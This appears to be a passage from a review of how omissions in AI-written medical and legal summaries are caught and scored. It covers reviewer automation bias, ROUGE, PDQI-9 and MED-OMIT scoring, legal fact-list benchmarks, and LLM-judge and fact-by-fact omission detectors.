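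Fox and colleagues report that physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the omissions and a similar share of the objective errors. This is surprising, since omissions should be harder to find. One possible reason is that a patient's message shows what the reply has to cover. If a patient asks for a refill and mentions chest pain, a doctor can see that a reply about only the refill isn't enough. A long chart gives the reviewer no such guide, so doctors may catch fewer omissions in chart summaries than in replies to messages. Four faulty drafts are too few to measure the difference between the two detection rates precisely.

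Even so, 90% of the physicians surveyed agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. Asking doctors whether they trust a tool is therefore a poor way to find out whether their checks work.

The same detection rate may not apply to scribe notes. If it did, doctors checking the notes would miss at least two of every three omissions, so halving the scribe's omissions would remove more of them than the check does.

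### Automation bias and the NYU Langone pilot

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation and disregard information that contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* describes two forms: following bad advice, and failing to act because the computer gave no prompt. The second is more relevant to omissions, because a doctor who would normally ask about allergies might not do so after reading a summary that looks complete. Heavy workloads and time pressure make both forms more likely.

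*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. All of them could see the image, so access to the source doesn't guarantee an independent check. According to the review, none of the studies it identified directly tested whether fluent text from generative models makes automation bias more likely.

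People often cite the NYU Langone pilot as an example of automation bias in AI summaries. In *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, William Small and colleagues used two summaries of each of 100 hospital stays, one by the patient's own clinicians and one by Epic's AI tool. Ten residents (doctors in training) edited the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They had ten minutes to read a patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary. On average, they changed 31.5% of the AI text and 44.8% of the clinicians' text.

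Senior physicians then compared the edited versions, with two physicians judging each pair. In 52 of the 200 comparisons, they found fewer fabrications and errors in the version clinicians had drafted. In 19 they found fewer in the AI-drafted version, and in the other 129 they found no difference. Most of the differences in the clinicians' favor were slight.

In *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* (Becker's Hospital Review), Small warned that AI can convince clinicians that its output is correct. The published paper lists automation bias as only one possible cause of the extra errors, along with the model's training, the prompt, how the tool processed the notes, and the study's design. The tool often worked from summaries of summaries, which frequently put events in the wrong order, so its drafts may have had more errors to begin with. The senior physicians rated only the edited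 versions, so their ratings can't show how many errors the residents missed.

The residents also didn't know which drafts came from the AI tool, so they could hardly have deferred to it unless they recognized its style, which Small and colleagues consider possible. Light editing isn't evidence of bias either, because a better draft needs fewer changes.

In the pilot, senior physicians rated the edited AI versions as more complete, by an average of 3 points on a scale from −10 to 10. The pilot therefore doesn't show that residents overlooked missing facts, though it does suggest that false statements can get through a hurried review.

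The residents removed an average of 396 characters from each AI draft and added 197. They had been instructed to make the text concise as well as complete, and much of what they cut was probably padding. Still, a reviewer who mostly deletes is unlikely to restore many missing facts and may delete others that matter.

### Law students with summaries and highlighting

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested two kinds of AI help on 206 students from nine American law schools. Each student read three complaints (the documents that open a lawsuit) and answered questions about them. Students randomly received a one-sentence AI summary of each complaint, AI highlighting of its text, both, or neither. The highlighting was darkest on the words that had most influenced the model's summary.

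Highlighting alone cut the average time by about 30%, from 22 minutes to under 16. Summaries alone did not affect speed. Students who had both were slower than those with highlighting alone, though the evidence for that difference is weak. Neither aid changed how well students found information in the complaints, and every group answered 85% to 88% of the factual questions correctly. The groups also gave similar ratings of whether the plaintiff should win, and students with AI help were as likely as the others to scroll to the end.

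It isn't clear why highlighting helped. Students who had it did no better than the others on questions whose answers were highlighted, so it did not help simply by pointing them to the right passages.

These results are reassuring about whether summaries distort a lawyer's judgment, but the conditions were favorable. Nielsen and colleagues used only summaries that two attorneys had both judged ready to publish. The students had no time limit and could see the whole complaint throughout. They also knew from the questions what to look for, whereas a lawyer checking a summary for omissions has no such list. For example, students had to name the state in which a debt collector had an address for service. The one-sentence summary of the case didn't mention it, so they could tell that they needed the complaint itself.

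Reviewers also differed when the team was choosing its summaries. Of 100 AI summaries, both attorneys approved 58 and at least one approved 91, so they disagreed about 33, even though each summary was only one sentence long.

### Drafts compared with a blank page

A reviewer who misses omissions may still produce a better note than a doctor who writes without AI, because doctors leave things out too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, raters found that some clinicians' summaries lacked detail and context, and that one had a significant omission. But the physicians in the study by Mehri and colleagues did better than the AI on completeness, so the advantage of starting from an AI draft depends on the tool and the doctor.

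*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for AI drafts. Six emergency physicians in Seoul wrote discharge notes for 50 cases by hand. After an hour's break, they edited AI drafts for the same cases. Other physicians then rated all the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing how each was produced.

| Type of note | Completeness | Conciseness | Median writing time |
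|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 4.03 | 4.11 | 69.5 seconds |
| AI draft, unedited | 4.34 | 3.98 | – |
| AI draft, edited by a physician | 4.23 | 4.23 | 32.0 seconds |

The edited drafts were more complete than the handwritten notes and took less than half the time. Some of this gain may come from practice, because the physicians had already seen every case. Editing made the drafts slightly less complete and more concise, which fits the pattern of deletions in New York.

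The team audited the 50 drafts and found six omissions. It then checked the handwritten notes for the same six items, and 21 of 36 had left them out too. Song and colleagues conclude that the missing items were probably unimportant, but the other 15 notes included them, so some physicians thought them worth recording. Another explanation for the overlap is that the model learned the department's habits, since the team had trained it on discharge cases from the same hospital. A doctor who would have left out a fact anyway is unlikely to notice that it is missing from a draft. The study doesn't report whether the physicians restored any of the six items, but all but the least experienced of the six physicians removed the one fabrication, a description of a splint and dressing that nobody had applied.

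A draft could also leave doctors more time for checking, but the evidence is mixed. Physicians in the Stanford discharge pilot thought they saved more than ten minutes per summary, while their computer logs showed three minutes at best, according to Stanford University (2026). *MedAgentBrief*, an abstract on the same pilot, reports that five of the seven physicians with earlier data for comparison became faster and two became slower. The researchers think physicians overestimated the savings because checking felt like less effort than writing. That lower effort may be a warning sign, since a thorough search for omissions would mean going back through the record.

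Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care message conversations, which found that AI drafts often missed clinical context and needed editing. This editing can add work for the clinic, but it can also mean that someone noticed what was missing.

### Aids for reviewers

Highlighting has the best evidence for saving time. Nielsen and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Norkute and colleagues in which two attorneys checked AI summaries of complaints. Highlighting the words that had influenced the model cut their average checking time from 148 seconds to 83, and the attorneys said it made them trust the summaries more. Highlighting the words that also appeared in the summary saved no time. The attorneys had to hand in acceptable work, but nobody scored its quality, so we can't tell from the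 experiment whether they missed more when they worked faster.

This kind of highlighting could make omissions harder to notice. It emphasizes the text that shaped the summary, so a clause the model did not use may stay unmarked and the reviewer may skim past it. A companion study of the same law students found that they spent the same share of their time on each section of a complaint with or without highlighting, which is somewhat reassuring. Lawyers working to a deadline might behave differently, and Nielsen and colleagues suggest testing the aid under time pressure.

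After its pilot, NYU Langone added links from every fact in an AI summary to the original note. Like other source links, these can't reveal an omission. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the hospital planned a randomized trial to measure the summary tool's effect on note quality and charting time, but it gives no results for the links. Small and colleagues call for research on whether notes would improve if doctors were warned about hallucinations or required to attest that they had checked a draft.

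Reviewers can better judge an omission when software names the fact that might be missing. Clinicians working with Lin and colleagues only had to judge ten candidate omissions per summary from each of two detection systems. Bedi and colleagues have compared clinicians' reviews with and without such flags.

As a simpler aid that needs no software, a clinician could list the three or four facts that the note must contain, such as a new allergy or a changed dose, before opening the draft, and then look for each one. This could help someone who was present or has already read the record, but not someone relying on the summary to learn about the patient. Researchers could test it by removing known facts from summaries and counting how many reviewers notice.

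## How medicine and law score a summary for missing content

The same omission can lower a summary's score sharply or hardly at all, depending on the scoring method. Some methods count the words a summary shares with a reference text, some rely on experts' ratings, and some check the summary against a list of facts. Medical researchers use all three, while recent legal evaluations mostly use lists of facts.

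### Counting shared words

ROUGE and BLEU are the traditional automatic scores for summaries and translations. Both compare a text with a reference, usually written by a person. ROUGE-1, the simplest version of ROUGE, counts the single words the two texts share. BLEU counts shared sequences of up to four words and lowers the score of texts shorter than the reference. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores, from 0 to 1, for three invented summaries.

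| Reference | Summary | ROUGE-1 (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| "The patient has a headache and no neck stiffness." | "The patient has a headache and neck stiffness." | 0.94 |
| "The patient has a headache and no neck stiffness." | "Headache, but the neck moves freely." | 0.40 |
| "The supplier's liability for all claims under this agreement is limited to the fees paid in the previous twelve months, except for fraud." | The same sentence without "except for fraud" | 0.93 |

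Deleting "no" reverses the finding, but the resulting summary scores more than twice as high as a correct one in different words. The deletion lowers the score even less in longer texts. A 300-word summary that matched its reference except for one missing "no" would score 0.998 on ROUGE-1 and about 0.99 on BLEU.

Schumacher and colleagues checked whether ROUGE scores fell as omissions increased. For GPT-4's summaries of simulated consultations, the scores did not correlate significantly with the number or importance of omissions. Neither did BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare words by meaning. Both scores correlated weakly with omissions in summaries by the older GPT-3.5, so they may help identify a poor summarizer but not the omissions of a good one. The comparison put both scores at a slight disadvantage because the reference notes covered the whole consultation, while the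 AI summaries covered only the patient's history.

In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) reject ROUGE and BLEU for legal work because counting shared words doesn't show whether a summary is accurate or which part of the source supports it.

### Expert rating scales

Many studies of AI scribes use the Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9), which was developed for notes written by clinicians. Raters score nine qualities of a note from 1 to 5, including accuracy, organization and usefulness. Thoroughness, the item most directly about omissions, means that the note covers every issue important to the patient. A note with the lowest mark for thoroughness and full marks for everything else would still score 41 out of 45.

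Another of the nine items is "succinct", so a note that leaves things out may gain marks for brevity. In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, raters gave AI scribes' notes their lowest average mark for thoroughness (3.4) and their highest for succinctness (3.9).

The scale's worst reliability result comes from an Australian emergency department. Walker, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *The 9-Item Physician Documentation Quality Instrument (PDQI-9) score is not useful*, had two staff members rate each of 220 notes, half written with help from human scribes. The correlation between the two total scores was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. One note received 18 out of 45 from one rater and 41 from the other.

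Walker and colleagues also asked directly whether each note had omissions. The two raters agreed on 121 of the 220 notes, or 55%. Raters reported omissions in about 42% of notes, and two people guessing at that rate would agree about 51% of the time.

These raters had no training in the scale, spent about three minutes on each note and saw only the note. They could tell that a note lacked a discharge plan, but not that it left out an allergy the patient had mentioned. The result is a reason for caution about rating notes without the source record, but it doesn't show that trained raters with the record would do as badly.

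*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* (2025) describes a version for AI summaries, PDSQI-9, whose raters do read the source notes. Researchers at the University of Wisconsin developed it with others, including staff at Epic. PDSQI-9's definition of thoroughness separates "pertinent" omissions, which could directly affect decisions about care, from "potentially pertinent" ones, which would only be useful to know. For example, if a specialist asked the family doctor to order a bone density scan, leaving the request out of the family doctor's summary is a pertinent omission. If the specialist has already ordered the scan, leaving it out is only potentially pertinent.

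A summary gets 5 for thoroughness if it has no pertinent or potentially pertinent omissions, and 4 if it has only potentially pertinent ones. It gets 3 if it has one pertinent omission, 2 if it also has several potentially pertinent ones, and 1 if it has more than one pertinent omission. This would correctly rank Summary B, which omitted only the anaphylaxis after penicillin, below Summary A with its four minor gaps. But Summary B would get 3 out of 5, the same as a summary that omitted only the request for a bone scan.

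Seven trained physicians completed 779 ratings with PDSQI-9, typically in 10 or 11 minutes each. The most prominent reliability figure, an intraclass correlation of 0.867, is for the average of five physicians' scores. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures how closely individual physicians agree after allowing for chance, was 0.575. For thoroughness, the two figures were 0.793 and 0.421. A hospital that has one doctor rate each summary should expect reliability closer to the lower figures.

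Even those agreement scores may be optimistic, because the researchers told models to put errors in many of the summaries, and raters agree more easily when quality varies widely. Raters also disagreed more about thoroughness when the source notes were longer. The typical patient's notes were only about 3,000 words, so agreement could be worse for a full chart.

Raters can disagree even when they have access to the source. In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues, 2026), pairs of residents listened to 31 calls about suspected heart attacks and rated AI summaries of them on an adapted PDQI. Their average kappa was 0.19, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

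One resident gave the lower average score to four of the five most disputed summaries, and often commented that information that could change treatment was missing. If this resident was right, averaging the two scores partly hid the problem. Wrenn and colleagues suggest that poor training, unclear definitions or the scale itself could explain the disagreement.

Low reliability figures don't always mean that raters disagree by much. In *A Bilingual Arabic-English Ambient AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, two groups of evaluators were never more than one point apart on thoroughness across 55 notes, but their intraclass correlation was only 0.35. This can happen when nearly all the notes get similar marks. That can't explain the Australian result, where raters gave some notes very different scores.

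Researchers also often change the scale. *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation* dropped one item and redefined another, and Wrenn and colleagues removed two items and added one for hallucination. Total scores from different studies are therefore hard to compare.

### MED-OMIT, step by step

MED-OMIT, the fact-based method that Schumacher and colleagues developed, weights each fact by its effect on a simulated diagnosis. GPT-4 carries out the steps:

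1. From the conversation, it lists up to ten possible diagnoses and labels each probable, possible or unlikely.
2. It breaks the conversation into separate facts.
3. It compares these facts with the summary and marks any that are wholly or partly missing.
4. It sorts the facts by their importance to the list of diagnoses, which gives the weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.1 mentioned earlier.
5. It groups the facts that support or count against each diagnosis, and then groups those that point to the same underlying process in the body. A fact in a group of *n* gets a uniqueness score of 1/*n*.

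The penalty for an omitted fact is its importance weight or its highest uniqueness score, whichever is larger:

penalty = max(importance weight, 1/n₁, 1/n₂, …)

The summary's total is the sum of these penalties.

The uniqueness score increases the penalty for omitting the only clue to an unlikely diagnosis. If fever, headache and chills all point to inflammation, each has a uniqueness score of 1/3, because a doctor could still suspect inflammation if one were missing. But if eating iceberg lettuce is the only fact that points to *Listeria*, a foodborne infection, its uniqueness score is 1. Omitting it then carries the same penalty as omitting a critical fact, even if step 4 gave it a weight of only 0.1.

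The summary of the 49-year-old woman with fatigue has a total penalty of 1.8 for omissions. Leaving out her low hemoglobin adds 1, and leaving out her reduced heart function adds 0.5. The trip to Vermont, the cheeseburgers and her statement that she had no shortness of breath or trouble lying flat add 0.1 each. The weight for that statement looks too low. She has heart failure and swollen legs, so the absence of breathing symptoms helps a doctor judge whether her condition is getting worse.

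MED-OMIT measures only how an omission affects diagnosis. A past reaction to penicillin doesn't help explain why someone is tired, so omitting it would probably get a penalty of 0.1, although the omission could kill the patient. A version for chart summaries would need to weight facts by their effect on treatment too.

Adding up the penalties also lets minor omissions outweigh a critical one. Schumacher and colleagues compare a summary that omitted one critical fact, a patient's swollen ankles, with another patient's summary that omitted five less important facts. They say the weights rank such pairs sensibly. But the critical omission has a penalty of 1.0 and the five others add up to 1.7, so the totals rank the summary with the critical omission as better.

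On this test, weighting the omissions also ranked the eight models in the same order as a plain count would have. GPT-4 averaged 3.7 omissions per summary and Llama 2 averaged 9.8, but the average penalty per omission was between 0.62 and 0.66 for every model.

Three doctors checked GPT-4's judgments on 330 facts. They agreed with 80% of its decisions about whether a fact was missing and with 89% of its importance ratings. They saw some of GPT-4's answers before giving their own, which may have raised agreement.

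Capping the score is one way to stop minor facts from outweighing a critical one. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) recommends that a safety-critical omission limit the total score, however much else the model gets right. The review cites work by Ismail and colleagues in which models covered most low-stakes administrative points but often left out emergency referrals and warnings about unsafe treatments. That research concerns clinical reasoning in general, but a cap would work the same way for summaries.

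### Lists of facts in law

Farzi and colleagues apply fact-based scoring to depositions, which are transcripts of witnesses' sworn pretrial testimony. A model extracts facts from the transcript, each with the page and line numbers that support it. Another model then scores each fact as fully present in the summary (2), partly present (1) or missing (0), and explains what is missing.

The middle score is useful when a summary drops a qualifier. If a witness testified that the traffic light was "probably" red and the summary leaves out "probably", the summary could get 1 instead of 2. MED-OMIT would count the whole fact as omitted.

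Lawyers can use the results to compare two summaries or improve one. The software shows which facts appear in both summaries, in only one or in neither, and a lawyer can click on a missing fact to see the testimony. But all facts count equally, so a driver's admission of drinking before a crash has the same weight as the driver's job title. Farzi and colleagues plan to let users mark facts as vital.

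The software is a prototype, set up with nine public depositions, and Farzi and colleagues report no test of its accuracy. Its list of facts includes only what the model extracts, so if the model leaves out the drinking, the software won't show it as missing from the summary.

In February 2025, Vals AI published a comparison of four commercial legal tools with lawyers. Law firms supplied 20 documents, instructions for summarizing them, and human-written lists of the facts that a good summary of each had to contain. A language model marked each of the 197 required facts as a pass or a fail, and the score is the percentage passed.

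| Author of summary | Requirements passed |
|---|---|
| CoCounsel | 77.2% |
| Harvey Assistant | 72.1% |
| Oliver | 62.4% |
| Vincent AI | 58.9% |
| Lawyers | 50.3% |

The lawyers failed about 98 of the 197 requirements and CoCounsel about 45. The lawyers worked independently, had two weeks and didn't know they were in a study. They wrote the shortest answers, perhaps because nobody had told them who would read the summaries or why. Longer answers tended to score higher, and the scoring did not deduct points for unnecessary detail. But CoCounsel scored highest with fairly short summaries, so length does not fully explain the scores.

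One document was a rule of more than 100 pages that requires investment advisers to report suspicious transactions. Three of the four tools missed requirements, most often the one stating that the duty applies to transactions of at least $5,000. In a separate test, which asked questions about documents, the lawyers correctly said that a contract allowed termination for breach but left out that the other side sometimes had time to fix the breach first. All the tools included this. A client who ended the contract immediately could breach it, but under this scoring the omission lowers the score no more than any other failed requirement.

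The results also depend on what the law firms considered essential, and Vals AI acknowledges that another firm might have chosen differently. It reviewed the failing marks a second time but describes no second review of the passes, so the model may have wrongly passed some omissions. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and at least one of the vendors included was a Vals AI customer.

### Errors in the reference answers

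Any score based on a reference assumes that the reference is complete and correct. Fox and colleagues tested this assumption on two public collections of simulated consultations, PriMock57 and ACI-Bench, by having a model compare the clinicians' notes with the transcripts. All 98 usable notes had at least one material discrepancy. The average was 10.7 per note in PriMock57 and 7.1 in ACI-Bench.

The team had told the model not to count valid paraphrases. The 53 terse PriMock57 notes mentioned earlier had 1,030 discrepancies, and the model graded 345 of them as critical.

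A faulty reference can make a worse AI note score higher than a better one. If the clinician's note used as the reference leaves out an allergy, an AI note that also leaves it out loses no points, while one that includes it may score lower because the extra words or facts don't match the reference. Schumacher and colleagues used ACI-Bench notes as the references for their ROUGE scores, which may be another reason those scores didn't track omissions.

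Fox and colleagues avoided this problem by building their lists of facts from the transcripts. They tested the method on consultations they had written themselves, where they already knew the facts. It recovered 646 of 650 facts, excluding three of the 30 attempts, which had failed an earlier check.

The method is harder to use on summaries of patient charts and court files, because the source may run to hundreds of pages and the model extracting the facts may miss some. The legal tests have not had a similar audit. GAVEL uses the experts' case summaries as its standard, and Vals AI does not report checking the law firms' lists against the documents.

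### Grading severity

Weights help only if people or models can assign them consistently. Fox and colleagues had two models grade the severity of 171 details without written criteria, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.18. Two models that graded 683 details with a written rubric reached a kappa of 0.66.

The rubric probably helped, but the two tests also differed in other ways. The first pair of models were successive versions from the same family, the second pair came from different families, and the two tests used different sets of details. The rubric also made the models' grades more severe overall, so counts of critical omissions from grading with the rubric aren't comparable to counts from grading without it.

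Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, later applied the rubric to findings from the team's audit of commercial scribes. Their grades matched the existing ones in 25 of 32 cases and were one grade away in the other seven. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the clinicians graded different findings, so the test doesn't show how often they would agree with each other. The team's test of omission detection also has only three grades (critical, supporting and peripheral), so a difference of one grade can change whether an omission counts as critical.

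### How far the two fields differ

Medical evaluations often grade harm, but some use checklists, as legal evaluations often do. *Comparing audiovisual visit and in-person visit note quality* used QNOTE, an established instrument for scoring named parts of a note, such as the patient's main complaint and the treatment plan. *Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* added 18 elements to PDQI-9, including a medication list and the reason for the visit.

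These checklists mostly cover the parts that any note should have. A note can pass the item for a medication list even if its list omits the patient's blood thinner. Kernberg, Anderson and their colleagues tested AI scribes with checklists that named each patient's own facts, but they had to write a new checklist for every simulated visit.

In law, similarly, GAVEL's 26 items apply to any civil rights lawsuit, while the law firms wrote the Vals requirements separately for each document. Law differs more clearly from medicine in grading harm, because GAVEL, the Vals report and the deposition software do not distinguish an omission that could change a client's decision from one that couldn't.

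Harm may be harder to grade in law because it depends on the client. The confidentiality exception in the invented software contract was worth more than $2 million to the customer whose data leaked, but it would matter little to a customer who had shared nothing confidential. Before testing a tool, a law firm could still grade its checklist items for a particular client, then fail any summary that omitted a critical one.

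## Automatic detection of missing content

People can score only a small sample of summaries. To check all of them, a hospital or vendor can use an LLM judge, a language model prompted to read the source record and the summary and report problems. LLM judges are fairly good at finding false statements but poor at finding omissions. Most methods that are better at finding omissions first determine what the summary should contain, then check whether it's there.

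### Asking a judge whether anything is missing

Testing judges requires notes that lack a known fact. Fox and colleagues had found errors in all of the published clinicians' notes they audited, so they repaired the notes before building 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. The copy lacks a fact in 298 pairs and has an added or altered statement in the other 202. The results below come from the 495 pairs they kept for evaluation.

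Removing a fact completely was hard because about a third of the facts in the clean notes appeared in more than one place. Of 126 attempts to delete every trace of a fact, 55 failed the team's checks, mostly because the fact was still there or the note no longer read naturally.

The team tested eight judge designs, which all used the same GPT model but varied in three ways. The judge either checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether the note left out anything important. It either answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10. It ran either once, or eight times with the answers combined.

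The main measure is how often a judge scored the flawed note below the clean version of the same note, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would give 0.5. The eight judge designs got 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

Four of the eight had no instruction to look for omissions, so their low scores are unsurprising. The table shows the other four, which are a fairer test.

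| Judge's answer | Ranking, added or altered content | Ranking, omissions | Notes with an omission flagged | Clean notes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no, asked once | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Yes or no, asked eight times | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Score, asked once | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
| Score, asked eight times | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

The last two columns matter most in practice, because a hospital has only one version of each note and no clean version to compare it with. The last column is the false alarm rate, the share of clean notes that the judge wrongly flags. The yes-or-no judges flagged about two-fifths of the notes with omissions, but also nearly a third of the clean ones. The scoring judges flagged very few notes of either kind.

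Changing the prompt's wording helped a little. The prompt for the judge in Composo's product includes a line stating that omissions are not errors. With that line, the judge flagged 16.4% of the notes with omissions. Deleting the line lowered this to 13.1%, and adding an instruction to report omissions raised it to 25.6%. The false alarm rate was 12.1% with all three prompts, so even the best one was not much use.

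### Why a gap is hard to find

Fox and colleagues' explanation is that a false statement gives the judge text to compare with the transcript, while an omission does not. They build on *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), a test in which 14 models were given a document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, and had to identify the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed changes to software. A simple program could solve the task by comparing the two versions line by line.

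The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 of 71.2%. Fu and colleagues then gave three of the models poems and software changes with extra lines inserted. The models found nearly all the added lines in the poems and scored at least 86% on the software changes. When lines were missing from the same kinds of text, they scored between 29% and 74%.

Nearly all current language models use a mechanism called attention, which weighs how relevant each piece of the input is to the next word of output. Fu and colleagues suggest that a gap gives this mechanism nothing to attend to. When they put a marker wherever a line was missing, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3% and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2% to 62.1%.

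This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because a marker also shows the model where to look, which would help whatever the cause. Markers can't help with checking summaries, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing.

Newer models may do much better at spotting deleted lines than the ones tested in *AbsenceBench*, which date from 2025 or earlier, but that would not show that they can find omissions in summaries. A clinical note rewords and condenses the conversation, so most of the transcript's lines are missing for good reason, and a model checking the note has to decide which of them matter.

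The eight judges had to answer without reasoning first, which keeps costs down. When one judge was allowed to reason at length on a subset of 151 pairs, its ranking score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.67. Its score for added and altered content also rose, and the gap between the two scores widened.

Fox and colleagues repeated two of the designs with a model from a second family, Gemini 3.1 Pro. The judge that checked for omissions and gave a single score ranked 96% of pairs correctly when content had been added or altered, but only 68% when it had been omitted, so omissions were still harder to detect. However, it flagged 19.9% of the notes with omissions and only 2.1% of the clean ones, far better than the GPT model with the same prompt. Some of this improvement may come from reasoning, which users can't switch off completely in Gemini. A hospital can't assume that one model's detection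 rate will apply to another.

### Listing the facts and checking each one

A model can answer "Does the note mention the penicillin allergy?" more easily than "Is anything missing?" because the narrower question gives it something to look for. MED-OMIT uses this idea to score summaries, and Fox and colleagues turned it into a detector with four steps:

1. A model lists the clinically important facts in the transcript, without seeing the note. It finds about 39 per consultation.
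2. Another model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, and grades the severity of the rest.
3. A model looks for each fact in the note and marks it as present, partly present or absent. The software then double-checks the absent ones.
4. The software flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

This pipeline flagged 24.6% of the notes that had an omission and 39.7% of the notes whose missing fact was critical. Its false alarm rate was 2.7%. Each flag includes the missing fact, so a clinician can check it quickly.

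On the subset of 151 pairs, the rule about critical facts in step 4 caught 20.6% of the notes with omissions, while flagging notes that cover a low percentage of the facts caught 7.6%, with the same false alarm rate. One missing fact out of 38 barely changes the percentage, a weakness that recall shares. Clean notes covered 95.3% of the facts on average, and notes with an omission covered 92.9%.

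Fox and colleagues also tested whether the list of facts was enough on its own by giving it to an ordinary judge and still asking for one overall score. The judge's ranking score for omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact, reached 0.79, so most of the gain came from the separate verdicts.

The other method that worked was a single prompt. The team produced it with an optimizer, software that has a model rewrite a prompt repeatedly and keeps the versions that score better. One of the resulting prompts told the judge to list the facts in the transcript, check each against the note, then give a score. At first this prompt did little better than the ordinary judges, because the judge had no room to work through the list. With room to reason, the judge gave most clean notes a perfect 10. The team ran the prompt three times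 on each note and flagged the note if at least two scores were below 10. This caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%.

Suppose a clinic produces 1,000 notes, of which 150 have an omission. At these rates, the pipeline would flag 37 of those 150 and 23 of the complete notes. The prompt would flag 55 of the 150 and 53 of the complete notes. Both would miss most of the notes with omissions. The prompt is cheaper, at about 5 cents a note compared with 45 cents, but it flags a note only with a low score, so the clinician has to find what is missing.

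It is less clear that the prompt works because it has the model list the facts. With a plain prompt and the same room to reason, the model ranked the subset of pairs just as well. The flagging rule depends on clean notes getting a perfect 10, and Fox and colleagues did not test whether the plain prompt would also produce those scores. Gemini did give most clean notes a 10 with a plain prompt. When the team flagged every score below 10, Gemini caught 44.9% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 9.6% of the clean ones. A capable model with time to reason may not need to be told to list the facts.

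The evidence for the pipeline is stronger. Even when an ordinary judge was given the list and allowed to reason, its ranking score was 0.70, well below the pipeline's 0.79. When Gemini did the checking, the pipeline had a modest advantage over Gemini's ordinary judge, despite being much more expensive. It caught 22.1% of the notes with omissions, compared with 16.5% for the ordinary judge, and both had a false alarm rate of 2.1%.

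Neither method matched its earlier error rates when tested on real scribe notes. The team ran both on 261 notes from its audit of commercial scribes. Of these notes, 87 had a confirmed omission and 174 had no confirmed error.

| Method | Notes with a confirmed omission flagged | Notes with no confirmed error flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single prompt | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Real notes leave out more than the test notes did, so both methods flagged far more of them. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably actual omissions, because the audit panel was very strict about confirming errors. When the team lowered the score at which the prompt flagged a note, the prompt caught 32.2% of the confirmed omissions, with a false alarm rate of 5.2%. A hospital would have to set this threshold using its own notes. The pipeline's flags were often specific enough to be useful.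 In 34 of the 45 notes it flagged correctly, it seemed to identify the same missing fact that the panel had confirmed.

The pipeline is poor at detecting fabrications because adding a false statement to a note doesn't remove any facts from it. A hospital that used the pipeline would need a separate check for unsupported claims.

The severity grades are also uncertain. Sebastian Fox, the physician who led the study, graded ten of the missing facts that had triggered flags and agreed that one was critical. After reading the model's reasons, he agreed that six were, and thought the other four mattered but were less serious. No clinician from outside the team has reviewed the judges' verdicts, and the company designed the pipeline itself.

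### When the fact survives elsewhere

In 57 of the 293 omission pairs, the team deleted the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might have nothing about penicillin under "Allergies" but still have "clarithromycin, because of penicillin allergy" in the treatment plan.

Neither method could detect these cases. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes, and the single prompt flagged four (7%), about the same as its false alarm rate. When the team had removed every trace of the fact, the prompt flagged 53%.

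The detectors may not have been wrong here, since the note still conveys the fact. But in 55 of the 61 such pairs the team built, the remaining statement was under a different heading, where a hurried reader might miss it.

Fox and colleagues suggest checking each section of the note separately, which would flag the allergy as misplaced, but they have not tested this. It could cause more false alarms, because a good note doesn't repeat a fact in every section where it might be relevant. The software would therefore need information about which facts belong in which section.

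### Learning salience from past summaries

Hospital records are much longer than consultations, so asking a model to judge the importance of everything in them is expensive. OmitEHR, the detector that Lin and colleagues built, instead learns salience from summaries that clinicians wrote in the past. It defines the candidate omissions in a summary as:

𝒪(B̂) = TopK(S; f_sal) ∩ {s ∈ S : f_cov(s, B̂) = 0}

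Here S is the set of sentences in the source record and B̂ is the AI summary. f_sal estimates each sentence's salience, and TopK selects the K sentences with the highest estimates. f_cov is 2 if the summary states a sentence's content directly, 1 if it reflects it indirectly and 0 if it leaves it out. A candidate omission is therefore one of the K selected sentences whose content is missing from the summary. Lin and colleagues set K to 100.

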